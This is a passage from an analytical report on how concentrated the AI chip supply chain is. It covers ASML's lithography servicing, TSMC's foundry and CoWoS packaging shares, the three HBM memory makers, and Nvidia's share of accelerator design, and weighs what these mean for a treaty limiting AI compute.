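Some of what these engineers know is hard to write down. Dylan gives the example of the wiring around the light source's nozzle, which people learn to replace only through experience. Even a chipmaker with its own skilled engineers would need spare parts, including mirrors from Zeiss and components for the light source.

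ASML's sales from service and upgrades were €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its total sales and 26 percent more than the year before. In the first half of 2026 they were €5.25 billion, or 29 percent of total sales. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, linked the growth in 2025 partly to the rising number of EUV machines in use, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*.

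This revenue includes upgrades that increase what existing machines can do. In 2025 ASML upgraded machines already in its customers' fabs to the full specification of its latest standard model. Limiting only the number of new machines would miss this growth in capacity, so a treaty would also have to cover upgrades, and probably spare parts.

It is less clear how long a fab could manage without ASML. The opinion post on the EU's power assumes that the machines need some maintenance from ASML but leaves open how much. ASML warns investors that customers may do more of the servicing themselves or hire other companies for it. That is presumably easier for old DUV machines, which many engineers know well, than for the latest EUV ones. No chipmaker has had to run EUV production without ASML's help, so any estimate is partly guesswork.

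### Making AI chips without EUV

ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines, but it would be misleading to say it has one on the equipment needed to make AI chips, because DUV machines can make them too.

Even the most advanced fabs use both EUV and DUV machines. They print the finest and most critical patterns on a chip with EUV and most of the others with DUV. A chipmaker without EUV has to use DUV for the finest patterns too, even though a single DUV exposure cannot produce lines that narrow.

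Chipmakers get around this with multiple patterning. They split one dense pattern into two or more sparser ones and print them in turn, with the lines of one falling between the lines of another. In another version, they print a set of lines, coat the sides of the lines with a thin film and remove the original lines. The film from both sides of each line remains, leaving twice as many lines. Repeating the process doubles the number again.

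Both methods add exposures, etching, cleaning and inspection, and splitting the pattern also requires more masks. ASML says that using EUV for a single exposure avoids much of this work and improves the yield. The company has an interest in selling its most expensive machines, but there is little dispute that EUV reduces the work and improves the yield. Small losses accumulate with each added pass, so if a chip needed 20 extra passes and each one ruined 1 percent of the dies, about 18 percent would be lost.

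Public evidence on the size of the penalty is thin, because chipmakers keep their yields secret. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes seven-nanometre chips with DUV, charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for seven- and five-nanometre chips, and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's. With a third of the yield, SMIC would have to process three times as many wafers for the same number of working chips. The higher price would not cover the cost of the extra wafers unless SMIC accepted much thinner profits than TSMC or received subsidies. The figures are nearly three years old, and SMIC has had time to improve. Part of the difference may also come from SMIC's shorter experience rather than its machines, since TSMC ran its first seven-nanometre process profitably with DUV alone.

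That process made the A100, Nvidia's leading accelerator from 2020 to 2022, so DUV machines have already produced chips that companies used to train the most capable AI systems of their time. Newer accelerators pack more transistors into the same area and do more work per unit of electricity. A data centre with DUV-made chips would need more chips and more power to do the same work.

Memory makers also managed without EUV for a long time. Micron made high-bandwidth memory for AI accelerators with DUV alone and did not use EUV in mass production until 2025, for a later generation of memory chips. But according to heise online, memory makers are using EUV for more and more layers of each chip and now regard it as essential.

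A market that includes DUV machines has more than one supplier but is still very concentrated. ASML names Canon and Nikon as its main DUV competitors, but only Nikon competes with it in immersion machines, which chipmakers need for seven-nanometre chips. Dylan describes ASML's share of immersion machines as dominant. If Nikon made one in ten of them and ASML made the rest, the HHI would be 8,200. Including DUV machines would also add Japan as a supplier country. CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, an older brief from a Georgetown University research centre, found that only Dutch and Japanese companies sold the lithography equipment needed for chips of 45 nanometres and below.

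The machines that chipmakers already own are a bigger complication than Nikon. ASML sold 653 DUV machines in 2024 and 2025, about seven times as many as EUV machines, and expects to be able to make about 130 immersion machines in 2026. A third of all the machines it sold in 2025 went to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Many of the DUV machines are older types for simpler chips and can't make advanced processors. But a limit on EUV machines alone would still let chipmakers use all their immersion machines to print chips of the A100's generation.

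## How much of leading-edge chipmaking and packaging does TSMC hold?

ASML sells nearly all its EUV machines to five chipmakers, but only TSMC uses them to make AI processors for other companies on a large scale. Claims about TSMC's dominance often confuse four different shares. TSMC receives 75 percent of worldwide foundry revenue. Its share is at least 87 percent for chips of the five-nanometre generation and newer. It probably makes more than 90 percent of AI accelerators, and it does about 90 percent of the packaging that joins them to their memory.

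### Four shares

The research firm Counterpoint estimates that TSMC took 75 percent of pure-play foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3* (2026). Samsung came second with 6.4 percent. For the second quarter, TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gave TSMC 72.5 percent, almost the same as Counterpoint's 73. The share is rising quickly, up from 65 percent in the second quarter of 2024, according to Counterpoint Research's *global semiconductor foundry market share*. But this market includes simple chips for cars and household appliances and leaves out the processors that Intel makes for itself, so TSMC's share of it is a poor guide to its share of AI chips.

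Company revenue gives a minimum estimate of TSMC's share of newer chips. TSMC took in $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, probably about 85 percent of it from wafers and the rest from packaging, masks and other services. In its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC attributed 66 percent of its wafer revenue to the five-nanometre generation and newer, which comes to about $22.6 billion. Samsung's entire foundry business took in $3.26 billion. Even if all of that came from equally advanced chips, TSMC would have had 87 percent of the two companies' total. Samsung also sells many older chips, so TSMC's real share is probably above 90 percent. The calculation leaves out Intel's own processors and the Chinese foundry SMIC. It also measures revenue, so TSMC's share of wafers is somewhat lower if it charges more per wafer than Samsung.

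The evidence for TSMC's share of accelerators is mostly a list of its customers. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all have TSMC make their main AI chips. The exceptions are Chinese accelerators from SMIC and a few designs that Samsung makes, such as those of the start-up Groq. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which it attributes 1.12 million to China. Even if SMIC had made all of those, its share would be less than 6 percent, and many of them came from Nvidia. A reasonable estimate of TSMC's share is therefore more than 90 percent, though this describes the chips already in use better than those now being made.

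The 90 percent figure for packaging is older, taken by Akimitsu from TrendForce's data for 2025, and covers only CoWoS-type packaging. Many companies offer other kinds of advanced packaging, for phone chips for example, and TSMC's share of that wider market would be much smaller. For a limit on accelerators, the CoWoS market is the relevant one as long as customers can't easily switch to another type of packaging.

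### Where the 92 percent comes from

The often-repeated figure that Taiwan makes 92 percent of the world's most advanced chips comes from an April 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group. They estimated that in 2019 Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's capacity for logic chips below ten nanometres, and South Korea had the other 8 percent. Intel's most advanced process at the time was called ten-nanometre, so it wasn't counted. Akimitsu includes the 92 percent figure in a table of 2025 market figures, although the paper credits it to a 2021 study.

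The same two organisations published new estimates in May 2024. For 2022 they put Taiwan at 69 percent and South Korea at 31 percent. They expected Taiwan to fall to 47 percent by 2032 and the United States to rise from nothing to 28 percent.

These are shares of capacity by country, so they are not directly comparable with TSMC's share of sales. A Samsung production line in South Korea counts fully towards capacity even when it is half idle or makes chips for Samsung's own phones. That is probably why South Korea's share looks so large next to Samsung's foundry revenue. In 2019, "below ten nanometres" meant the newest chips, but the category now includes seven-nanometre processes that are about eight years old.

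### Why so few companies are left

GlobalFoundries and UMC, the fifth- and fourth-largest foundries, gave up on seven-nanometre chips around 2018, partly because of the cost. In July 2026 TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said would probably pay for four or more plants. That is up to $25 billion per plant, and $25 billion is more than three years of GlobalFoundries' current revenue.

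TSMC plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, almost five times the annual revenue of Samsung's foundry business. It can pay for this out of its own earnings. In the second quarter its operations brought in 783 billion Taiwan dollars in cash, and it spent 496 billion on plants and equipment. A competitor with few customers has to get the money from another business or a government and commit it early. Wei said it takes five to seven years to develop A14, TSMC's next major process, build the capacity and reach high volume.

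A new plant also has to produce enough working chips. A common approximation for the yield is:

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

Large AI chips are the hardest product for a second-best foundry to win, because defects ruin a greater share of large dies. Suppose an experienced foundry has 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre and a newcomer has 0.3. For a phone chip of one square centimetre, their yields are 90 and 74 percent, a gap the newcomer could make up for with a discount. For an accelerator die of eight square centimetres, the yields are 45 and 9 percent, so the newcomer needs five times as many wafers to make the same number of chips. Designers can reduce this disadvantage, though not eliminate it, by adding spare circuits, which let a company sell many dies that have a defect.

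Engineers lower the defect rate by tracing faults on finished wafers back to particular steps. A foundry that processes more wafers finds more faults, which gives an advantage to foundries that already have orders. TSMC also faces the early losses. It expected the start of two-nanometre production to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026, but it had very profitable older processes to cover the cost.

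Customers also have to trust the foundry with their designs and production schedule. TSMC sells no chips of its own, while Samsung sells phones and phone processors, and Intel sells processors that compete with AMD's and Nvidia's. Apple moved its phone processors from Samsung to TSMC in the mid-2010s, when Samsung was its main rival in phones. Customers rarely explain their choices, so it is hard to separate the effect of trust from that of quality and price. For example, Nvidia used Samsung for its gaming chips in 2020 and went back to TSMC for the next generation, although Samsung was hardly a competitor.

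Moving a chip to another foundry is expensive because engineers design an advanced chip around the rules of one foundry's process. TSMC also makes it easier for customers to stay. Its design rules for A13, a later version of its A14 process, will be compatible with A14's, so customers can reuse their designs.

Dependence on one supplier gives customers a reason to support an alternative supplier. Chen (October 2026) reported in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that people in the supply chain thought TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more openly.

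### Samsung, Intel and Rapidus

Samsung and Intel both had two-nanometre chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Samsung's was the Exynos 2600 phone processor, and Intel's was the Panther Lake laptop processor. Each company was making its own design, so the launches showed that the processes worked but not that other companies would pay to use them.

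TSMC caught up quickly in volume. Two-nanometre chips rose from 3 percent of its wafer revenue in the second quarter to 8 percent in the third, according to the Korean news report *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026). That share was worth roughly $3.2 billion, about equal to the second-quarter revenue of Samsung's whole foundry business.

Samsung is still the most credible alternative to TSMC. In its best-known contract, Tesla agreed in July 2025 to pay $16.5 billion through 2033 for chips from a new plant in Taylor, Texas. Farooqui (2026), in *Despite uptick, Samsung foundry revenue remained far behind TSMC in Q2 2026*, wrote that the business had begun to improve this year, with significant new orders. TrendForce mentions orders for base dies, the logic chips at the bottom of high-bandwidth memory stacks. But the Tesla contract averages only about $2 billion a year, and Samsung's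 market share has fallen from 10 percent in mid-2024 because TSMC is growing faster. Counterpoint has said every quarter since late 2025 that Samsung's main task is to improve the yield of its two-nanometre process.

Intel has modern plants and the support of the US government, which took a stake of about 10 percent in August 2025. In 2024, Intel announced Microsoft and Amazon as outside customers for its 18A process. Microsoft did not say what kind of chip it planned, and Amazon wanted a networking chip for AI data centres. Neither deal moved a leading accelerator away from TSMC.

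Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 with heavy government funding, is further behind. It made its first working two-nanometre transistors in July 2025, using technology from IBM, and plans volume production in 2027. TSMC expects to start volume production of A14 a year later. Rapidus has attracted some smaller designers, such as the AI chip start-up Tenstorrent, but it has not yet shown that it can make chips in large numbers at a reasonable yield.

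### How CoWoS works, and why it ran short

The name stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of the work:

1. TSMC makes the interposers on a silicon wafer. It etches narrow holes into the silicon, fills them with copper and builds layers of fine wiring on top.
2. Machines place tested processor dies and memory stacks on the wafer and connect them to the wiring through thousands of tiny metal bumps.
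3. Resin fills the gaps under the dies, and a harder resin encloses them.
4. Machines grind down the back of the wafer until the copper in the holes is exposed, and add larger bumps there.
5. A saw cuts the wafer into modules. Each module goes onto a substrate, gets a lid that carries away heat, and undergoes a final test.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a version called CoWoS-L, which replaces the single large piece of silicon with small silicon bridges set in an organic layer.

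A Blackwell package has two processor dies and eight memory stacks. If each of the ten attachments succeeded 99 percent of the time, almost one package in ten would fail, and the good parts inside would usually be lost too.

Before the AI boom, CoWoS was a small business for a few specialised chips. Orders then rose much faster than TSMC could add machines. In September 2023 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that the shortage was in CoWoS capacity, not AI chips, and that the company could meet only about 80 percent of its customers' needs. Outside estimates put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at around 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and around 75,000 at the end of 2025.

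The number of accelerators did not rise in proportion, because packages also became larger. A lithography machine can print at most 858 square millimetres in one exposure, and designers measure interposers in multiples of that area. By area alone, a standard wafer can hold fewer than 25 interposers at 3.3 times that size and fewer than 15 at 5.5 times. TSMC plans to offer interposers at 9.5 times in 2027, and no more than eight of those would fit. Each larger package does more computing, so a limit on the number of packages would restrict computing less every year unless it also accounted for their size.

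By January 2026, TSMC's managers considered its wafer supply the main bottleneck for AI, according to a Chinese summary of that month's earnings call in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. Counterpoint found that demand for wafers and packaging still exceeded supply in the third quarter. But TSMC had expanded packaging capacity about fivefold in two years, much less time than it needs to develop a new chipmaking process and build up production. CoWoS packaging is therefore a chokepoint now, but it is probably easier to expand than the fabs.

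Other companies mostly play minor roles in advanced packaging. The Taiwanese company ASE does some of the CoWoS work for TSMC, particularly the final steps. In February 2026 it forecast that its revenue from advanced packaging and testing would double that year to $3.2 billion. TSMC expected a low-teens percentage of its own revenue, or about $20 billion, to come from packaging. Amkor, an American company, is building a plant in Arizona that it expects to open in 2028. Intel offers EMIB, which uses small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of a large interposer. Of these alternatives, EMIB depends least on TSMC because a customer could use it without any TSMC packaging plant, but the customer would have to redesign the package first.

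### Where the plants are

These are the main plants outside China that make chips of the five-nanometre generation and newer, or that companies are preparing for them.

| Country | Place | Company | Newest generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Hsinchu and Kaohsiung | TSMC | 2 nm, in production |
| Taiwan | Tainan | TSMC | 3 nm, in production |
| South Korea | Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek | Samsung | 2 nm, in production |
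| United States | Phoenix, Arizona | TSMC | 4 nm, in production; 3 nm and 2 nm to follow |
| United States | Chandler, Arizona, and Hillsboro, Oregon | Intel | 18A, in production |
| United States | Taylor, Texas | Samsung | 2 nm, in preparation |
| Ireland | Leixlip | Intel | Intel 3, in production |
| Japan | Kumamoto | TSMC | 3 nm, in preparation |
| Japan | Chitose | Rapidus | 2 nm, trial production |

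TSMC's first Kumamoto plant, which makes older kinds of chips, is in volume production, and a second was under construction in October 2025, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. TSMC is also building a plant in Dresden, Germany, but it will make automotive and industrial chips, so it doesn't add to the hold Germany has on accelerators through Zeiss and Trumpf.

Unlike the CFC makers, TSMC does not need plants near its customers. It is building fabs abroad because American customers and governments want production outside Taiwan, and subsidies cover part of the cost. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 later.

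TSMC's Arizona plant has so far done less than it might seem to spread control of AI chip output among governments. The plant makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but they have to be shipped to Taiwan for packaging because TSMC's CoWoS plants are there. The US government could stop those wafers by closing the Arizona fab. Taiwan's government could also stop them, along with nearly everything else TSMC makes for AI.

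That will change once packaging plants open in Arizona. TSMC's additional $100 billion is for packaging as well as fabs, bringing its planned investment there to $265 billion. The United States would then be able to turn blank wafers into finished accelerators without Taiwan, though it would still need memory, much of it from South Korea. Stopping TSMC's output would then take two governments instead of one. Japan would become a third source of processed wafers when the three-nanometre plant in Kumamoto opens, but those wafers would still need packaging in Taiwan or the United States.

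Taiwan will remain the largest site for years. TSMC said in 2025 that about 30 percent of its capacity for two-nanometre and newer chips would eventually be in Arizona, with most of the rest in Taiwan. It is building 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next several years. It develops its new processes there, and Taiwanese officials said in late 2025 that TSMC's overseas plants should stay two generations behind.

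*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the period in which concentrated chipmaking makes AI hardware governable is getting shorter. TSMC's share has grown since 2024, so the period has lengthened if concentration is measured by company, but it is probably getting shorter if concentration is measured by territory. The paper cites an estimate that meters built into chips to record their use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began now, they would be in general use between 2032 and 2034. By then, if TSMC keeps to its plans, Arizona will have several more fabs and its own packaging plants.

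## How concentrated are high-bandwidth memory and accelerator design?

TSMC makes and packages the processors, but other companies supply the high-bandwidth memory that goes into the package, and TSMC's customers own the designs. Three companies make nearly all of this memory. Nvidia is the leading designer. In late 2025 it accounted for 38 percent of accelerators by number of chips, 61 percent by computing power and 77 percent by money.

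### From memory chip to stack

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of DRAM, the working memory used in laptops.

To build a stack, a memory maker etches thousands of narrow holes into each DRAM wafer and fills them with copper so signals can pass through the silicon. It then grinds the wafer down from the back to about 50 micrometres or less. It stacks and bonds eight, twelve or sixteen dies with their copper columns lined up. A base die at the bottom routes data between the memory and the processor. One bad bond can ruin the stack. If each bond fails 1 percent of the time, a maker loses 11 percent of its twelve-layer stacks and 15 percent of its sixteen-layer ones.

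Stacking makes room for many more data wires:

bandwidth = number of data wires × speed of each wire

An ordinary server memory module has 64 data wires, which carry 51 gigabytes a second at 6.4 gigabits a second each. A stack of HBM3E, the generation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, has 1,024 wires, which carry about 1,000 gigabytes a second at 8 gigabits a second each. HBM4, which went into volume production this year, doubles the number of wires. A circuit board has no room for that many wires, so the stacks have to share an interposer with the processor.

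AI needs the bandwidth because a language model's processor has to read the model's parameters from memory every time it produces another piece of text. If the parameters take up 100 gigabytes, a Blackwell chip with eight stacks could read them 80 times a second, while a server processor with twelve ordinary modules could read them six times. An operator can serve many users with each reading, but that doesn't make the reading faster.

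For large accelerators, HBM is a separate market from other memory. Matching the bandwidth of the eight HBM stacks would take about 156 ordinary memory modules or more than 60 of the fastest graphics memory chips. Nvidia's top gaming card has 16 graphics memory chips. A few designers avoid HBM. Groq's chips keep the model in memory built into the processor, which is extremely fast but takes up so much silicon that a large model needs hundreds of chips.

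### Three makers

Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* gives the following shares of HBM revenue. The last column is the concentration index (HHI) calculated from those shares.

| Quarter | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% | **4,760** |
| Q3 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% | **4,110** |
| Q4 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% | **4,170** |
| Q1 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% | **4,250** |
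| Q2 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% | **3,910** |

An index of 3,910 is equivalent to about 2.6 equal-sized firms. It is three to five times the estimates for worldwide CFC production in 1986 and well above the 2,958 for the American CFC market. Akimitsu gives 4,174, which matches the shares at the end of 2025.

Samsung more than doubled its share in a year and may now be ahead. The investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter of 2026 and SK hynix sold $7.6 billion, according to the Korean news report *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). Bernstein based this estimate on South Korean export statistics, which are a crude guide. In the September data, a kilogram of Samsung's exports was worth about four times as much as a kilogram of SK hynix's, and that gap is far too large to be a difference in price. Bernstein's growth rates also imply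 that the two companies were almost level in the second quarter, when Counterpoint had SK hynix well ahead.

If Micron kept its 18 percent share in the third quarter, Bernstein's figures would give Samsung about 44 percent and SK hynix 38 percent, for an HHI of about 3,700. Samsung would have overtaken SK hynix with almost no change in concentration.

The lead in HBM can change because each new generation has to pass customers' tests again. SK hynix dominated HBM3E, but Samsung began shipping HBM4 in volume in February. In June, TrendForce reported that problems with the data signals in SK hynix's HBM4 had delayed customers' approval and pushed full production into the third quarter. A company that has never made HBM would presumably need years to win approval, since even the market leader can lose months.

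A newcomer would also need to make good DRAM, and the number of companies that do so has been falling for decades. There were about twenty sizeable DRAM makers in the mid-1990s. Memory prices swing sharply, and each slump drove out companies that could not afford the next generation of plants. Germany's Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012, and Micron then bought Elpida. The three HBM makers now earn 87 percent of DRAM revenue. China's CXMT, the only other sizeable DRAM maker, has about 9 percent.

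### Where the memory plants are

Samsung makes its DRAM in Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek and stacks its HBM in Cheonan and Onyang. SK hynix makes its HBM in Icheon and Cheongju. These South Korean sites are all within about 100 kilometres of one another and account for roughly four-fifths of the world's HBM by revenue.

Micron is the only American company among the three HBM makers, but it makes most of its DRAM in Taichung, Taiwan, and Hiroshima, Japan. For now, hardly any of the three companies' plants are in the United States. Micron is building new fabs in Idaho and New York and an HBM packaging plant in Singapore, and SK hynix plans a packaging plant in Indiana.

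Memory makers also depend on TSMC. SK hynix has TSMC make the base dies for its HBM4, while Samsung makes its own. The finished stacks go to wherever the accelerators are packaged, mostly Taiwan. In September, however, 22 percent of South Korea's HBM exports went to Malaysia, perhaps for packaging.

### The shortage of 2026

A memory maker can use the same fabs for HBM and ordinary DRAM. Micron estimated in 2024 that a gigabyte of HBM3E took roughly three times as much wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. As AI companies ordered more HBM, the makers shifted capacity to it, and ordinary memory became scarce and expensive, as S&P Global (2026) described in March.

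AI data centres then began to need more ordinary memory as well. According to the Chinese news report *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (凤凰网, 2026), Counterpoint found that operators now install two GPUs per CPU instead of four, because AI agents give CPUs more to do. Each CPU in Nvidia's new Vera Rubin racks has 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, about three times as much as in the previous generation.

Worldwide DRAM revenue reached almost $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly five times the figure a year earlier. Nearly all of the increase came from higher prices. Counterpoint estimated that the quantity shipped grew only about 4 percent. TrendForce's revenue figure, reported in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), is just over $192 billion.

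North American cloud companies ordered extra server memory even after negotiating multi-year supply contracts, according to the Korean news report *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). TrendForce expects DRAM prices, including HBM, to rise another 15 to 20 percent in the fourth quarter. That would be a smaller rise than in the third quarter, partly because long-term contracts cap the price of about half of all purchases, and partly because PC and smartphone makers can hardly afford to pay more.

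The shortage affects DRAM in general, so it is weaker evidence about HBM than it first appears. HBM revenue nearly doubled in a year, while revenue from the ordinary memory in servers and PCs grew about sixfold. At Counterpoint's average price of $1.90 a gigabit, a gigabyte of DRAM costs about $15. Epoch AI estimated HBM at $10 to $20 a gigabyte before much of the price rise. If HBM prices haven't risen much since then, a wafer of ordinary memory now brings in more revenue than a wafer of HBM.

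That would explain why SK hynix moved some capacity to ordinary DRAM when its HBM4 was late. It would also fit TrendForce's forecast, in *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026), that HBM prices will pause this year and rise sharply in 2027.

The shortage shows that the memory makers have no spare capacity. Counterpoint expects most of the large new fabs to start production only in 2028. Until then, a company that wants to make much more HBM has to divert wafers from memory for phones, PCs or servers.

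### Three measures of Nvidia's share

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database estimates how many accelerators the largest designers ship and the chips' total computing power, measured in Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A chip that can do twice as many 8-bit calculations a second as an H100 counts as two. The shares below come from adding up the estimates for the third quarter of 2025, the last complete quarter in Epoch AI's table of chip production.

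| Designer | Chips | Computing power | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 38% | 61% | 77% |
| Google | 29% | 20% | 7% |
| Amazon | 21% | 10% | 4% |
| Huawei | 7% | 3% | 7% |
| AMD | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| **HHI** | **2,820** | **4,280** | **6,100** |

Counting chips understates Nvidia's position because its chips are more powerful. A B300, its best-selling accelerator that quarter, counts as 2.5 H100s, while Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of one. Measuring by spending overstates Nvidia's position because its prices include a large profit, whereas the database values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies paid their suppliers. Leaving out Google and Amazon would give Nvidia 87 percent of spending, close to the 86 percent that Akimitsu takes from analysts' estimates.

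Computing power is the most useful of the three measures for a limit on AI computing, but it is based on advertised speeds, and chips run well below those speeds when they are waiting for data. Epoch AI considers most of its estimates accurate only to within a factor of about 1.5 and has least confidence in Amazon's. Its totals leave out smaller designers, including Microsoft and Meta, so the real shares of these five are slightly lower.

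It is hard to tell whether Nvidia's share has risen or fallen since. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power equaled that of 2 million H100s, about two and a half times Google's figure for a year earlier. But the whole market has been growing at about the same rate since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, so Google may only have kept pace.

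Nvidia's revenue suggests that it has lost share. In August the company reported record quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, according to International Business Times' *NVIDIA's Record Quarter Confirms Chipmakers Are Winning the AI Boom* (2026). If three-quarters of that came from computing hardware, as in 2025, and prices stayed at the B300's 2025 level, Nvidia shipped the equivalent of about 4.2 million H100s. Google's output would then have risen from a third of Nvidia's to nearly half. But newer chips usually provide more computing power per dollar, so Nvidia's actual output was probably higher.

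### The rivals

Google has designed its own accelerators, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), for more than a decade and uses them to train and run its Gemini models. Epoch AI found that Google owned more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs.

Google decides the overall structure of its accelerators. Broadcom, a Californian chip company, turns that into a physical layout, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Broadcom does similar work for other customers, including OpenAI. These arrangements make it easier for a company to design an accelerator, because it can buy the skills it lacks. They also involve Broadcom in a large share of the accelerators that compete with Nvidia's, though it sells few under its own name.

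For years Google kept TPUs in its own data centres and rented out computing time on them, but it has now begun to sell the chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recounts that within two days in October 2026, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs and Oracle became the first big cloud company outside Google to offer them. In the same two days, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that roughly $400 billion of its computing commitments were tied to TPUs. A market definition that covers only chips sold between companies must therefore now include Google, which it used to exclude.

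Amazon designs its Trainium chips at a subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, and installs them in its own data centres, where Anthropic is the largest user. The head of Google's cloud business told investors in September that Google's TPU sales were twice the AI chip sales of its nearest rival among the big cloud companies, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026).

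AMD's chips are the closest to a direct replacement for Nvidia's, because they are general-purpose GPUs that AMD sells to anyone. Its MI355X has about the same peak speed as Nvidia's B300 and costs about a third less. AMD had only about 5 percent of computing power in 2025, and Morgan (2026), in *AMD Catches The Agentic AI Wave And Will Ride It Up Masterfully*, thought that it might not be taking any share of AI systems from Nvidia. AMD's small share, despite its chips' speed and lower price, suggests that buyers value something about Nvidia besides the chip.

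### Software and networking

One of Nvidia's advantages is CUDA, the software it released in 2007 for programming its GPUs. Programs written in CUDA run only on Nvidia's chips. Most AI researchers use higher-level tools such as PyTorch, but those tools call thousands of routines that engineers have tuned for CUDA over many years. On another company's chip, some of these routines run slowly or are missing, so somebody has to rewrite them.

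Concentration in accelerator design affects smaller users most. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts mentions of chips in AI researchers' publications and projects that Nvidia's chips will account for about 91 percent of them this year. That is far above Nvidia's share of computing power, because university groups generally buy chips that run their existing code.

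The largest buyers can do without CUDA more easily than others because a company that spends billions of dollars on chips can pay a team to rewrite the routines it uses most. Anthropic, for example, runs its Claude models on Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium chips.

Nvidia's other advantage is networking. A large model does not fit on one chip, so the chips working on it constantly exchange results and wait for one another. Its NVLink connects the 72 GPUs in a Blackwell rack, and each can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, about nine times what a fast connection between racks carries. Nvidia also sells the equipment that links racks, having bought the Israeli network company Mellanox in 2020. Networking brought in about $20 billion in the first three quarters of Nvidia's 2026 financial year, or 16 percent of its data-centre revenue.

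A rival therefore has to match a whole system as well as a chip. Google has done so with its own network, which joins as many as 9,216 TPUs into a single machine.

### Why Nvidia's customers design their own chips

Mostly, they do it to save money. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, another of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, costs about $6,400 to make, and lists its price as $37,000. Its prices also allow a comparison of what buyers pay for the computing power of one H100:

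- Nvidia B300: about $17,000
- AMD MI355X: about $10,800
- Amazon Trainium2: about $5,900
- Google TPU v7: about $5,000

Google paid about $3.6 billion for its TPUs in the third quarter of 2025. The same computing power in Nvidia B300s would have cost about $13.6 billion. Even with a generous discount, the saving in that one quarter would have paid for a very large design team. The comparison somewhat favors Google, because it uses advertised speeds and leaves out its design and software spending.

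Only a company that buys a huge number of chips can spread those fixed costs over enough of them, and AI has several such buyers. The largest American cloud companies own most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Nvidia's biggest customers are therefore the companies best able to replace it.

Companies that design their own chips can also leave out features they don't need, and they no longer depend entirely on Nvidia's decisions about who gets chips in a shortage. Having a workable alternative also helps a customer negotiate a better price from Nvidia, even if it still buys most of its chips there.

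### Who could enter, and who could stop them

Accelerator design, measured by computing power, has a slightly higher HHI than HBM (4,280 against 3,910), but it is much easier to enter. Google's engineers took about 15 months from starting their first TPU project to having the chip working in data centres. That chip was simple by today's standards, and a competitive accelerator now takes longer, but a designer doesn't have to build a factory. A new memory maker would need a fab costing many billions of dollars and a DRAM process of the kind its rivals took decades to develop.

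New accelerator designers do not make the memory supply less concentrated. According to TrendForce, Nvidia buys the most HBM and Google's purchases are growing fastest. Both buy from the same three memory makers and rely on the same foundry, TSMC.

The US government has legal authority over nearly every important accelerator designer. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all American, and they accounted for 97 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's table in the third quarter of 2025. Huawei had the rest. Some of the design work takes place outside the US, for example at Annapurna's offices in Israel. Authority over the memory makers is more divided. South Korea is home to two of the three and to most of the plants, while the third is American and manufactures mainly in Taiwan and Japan.

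Since December 2024, the United States has required a licence to send advanced HBM to China, even when a Korean company makes it in South Korea, because the chips depend on American technology and equipment.

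## How many firms and states would have to agree at each layer?

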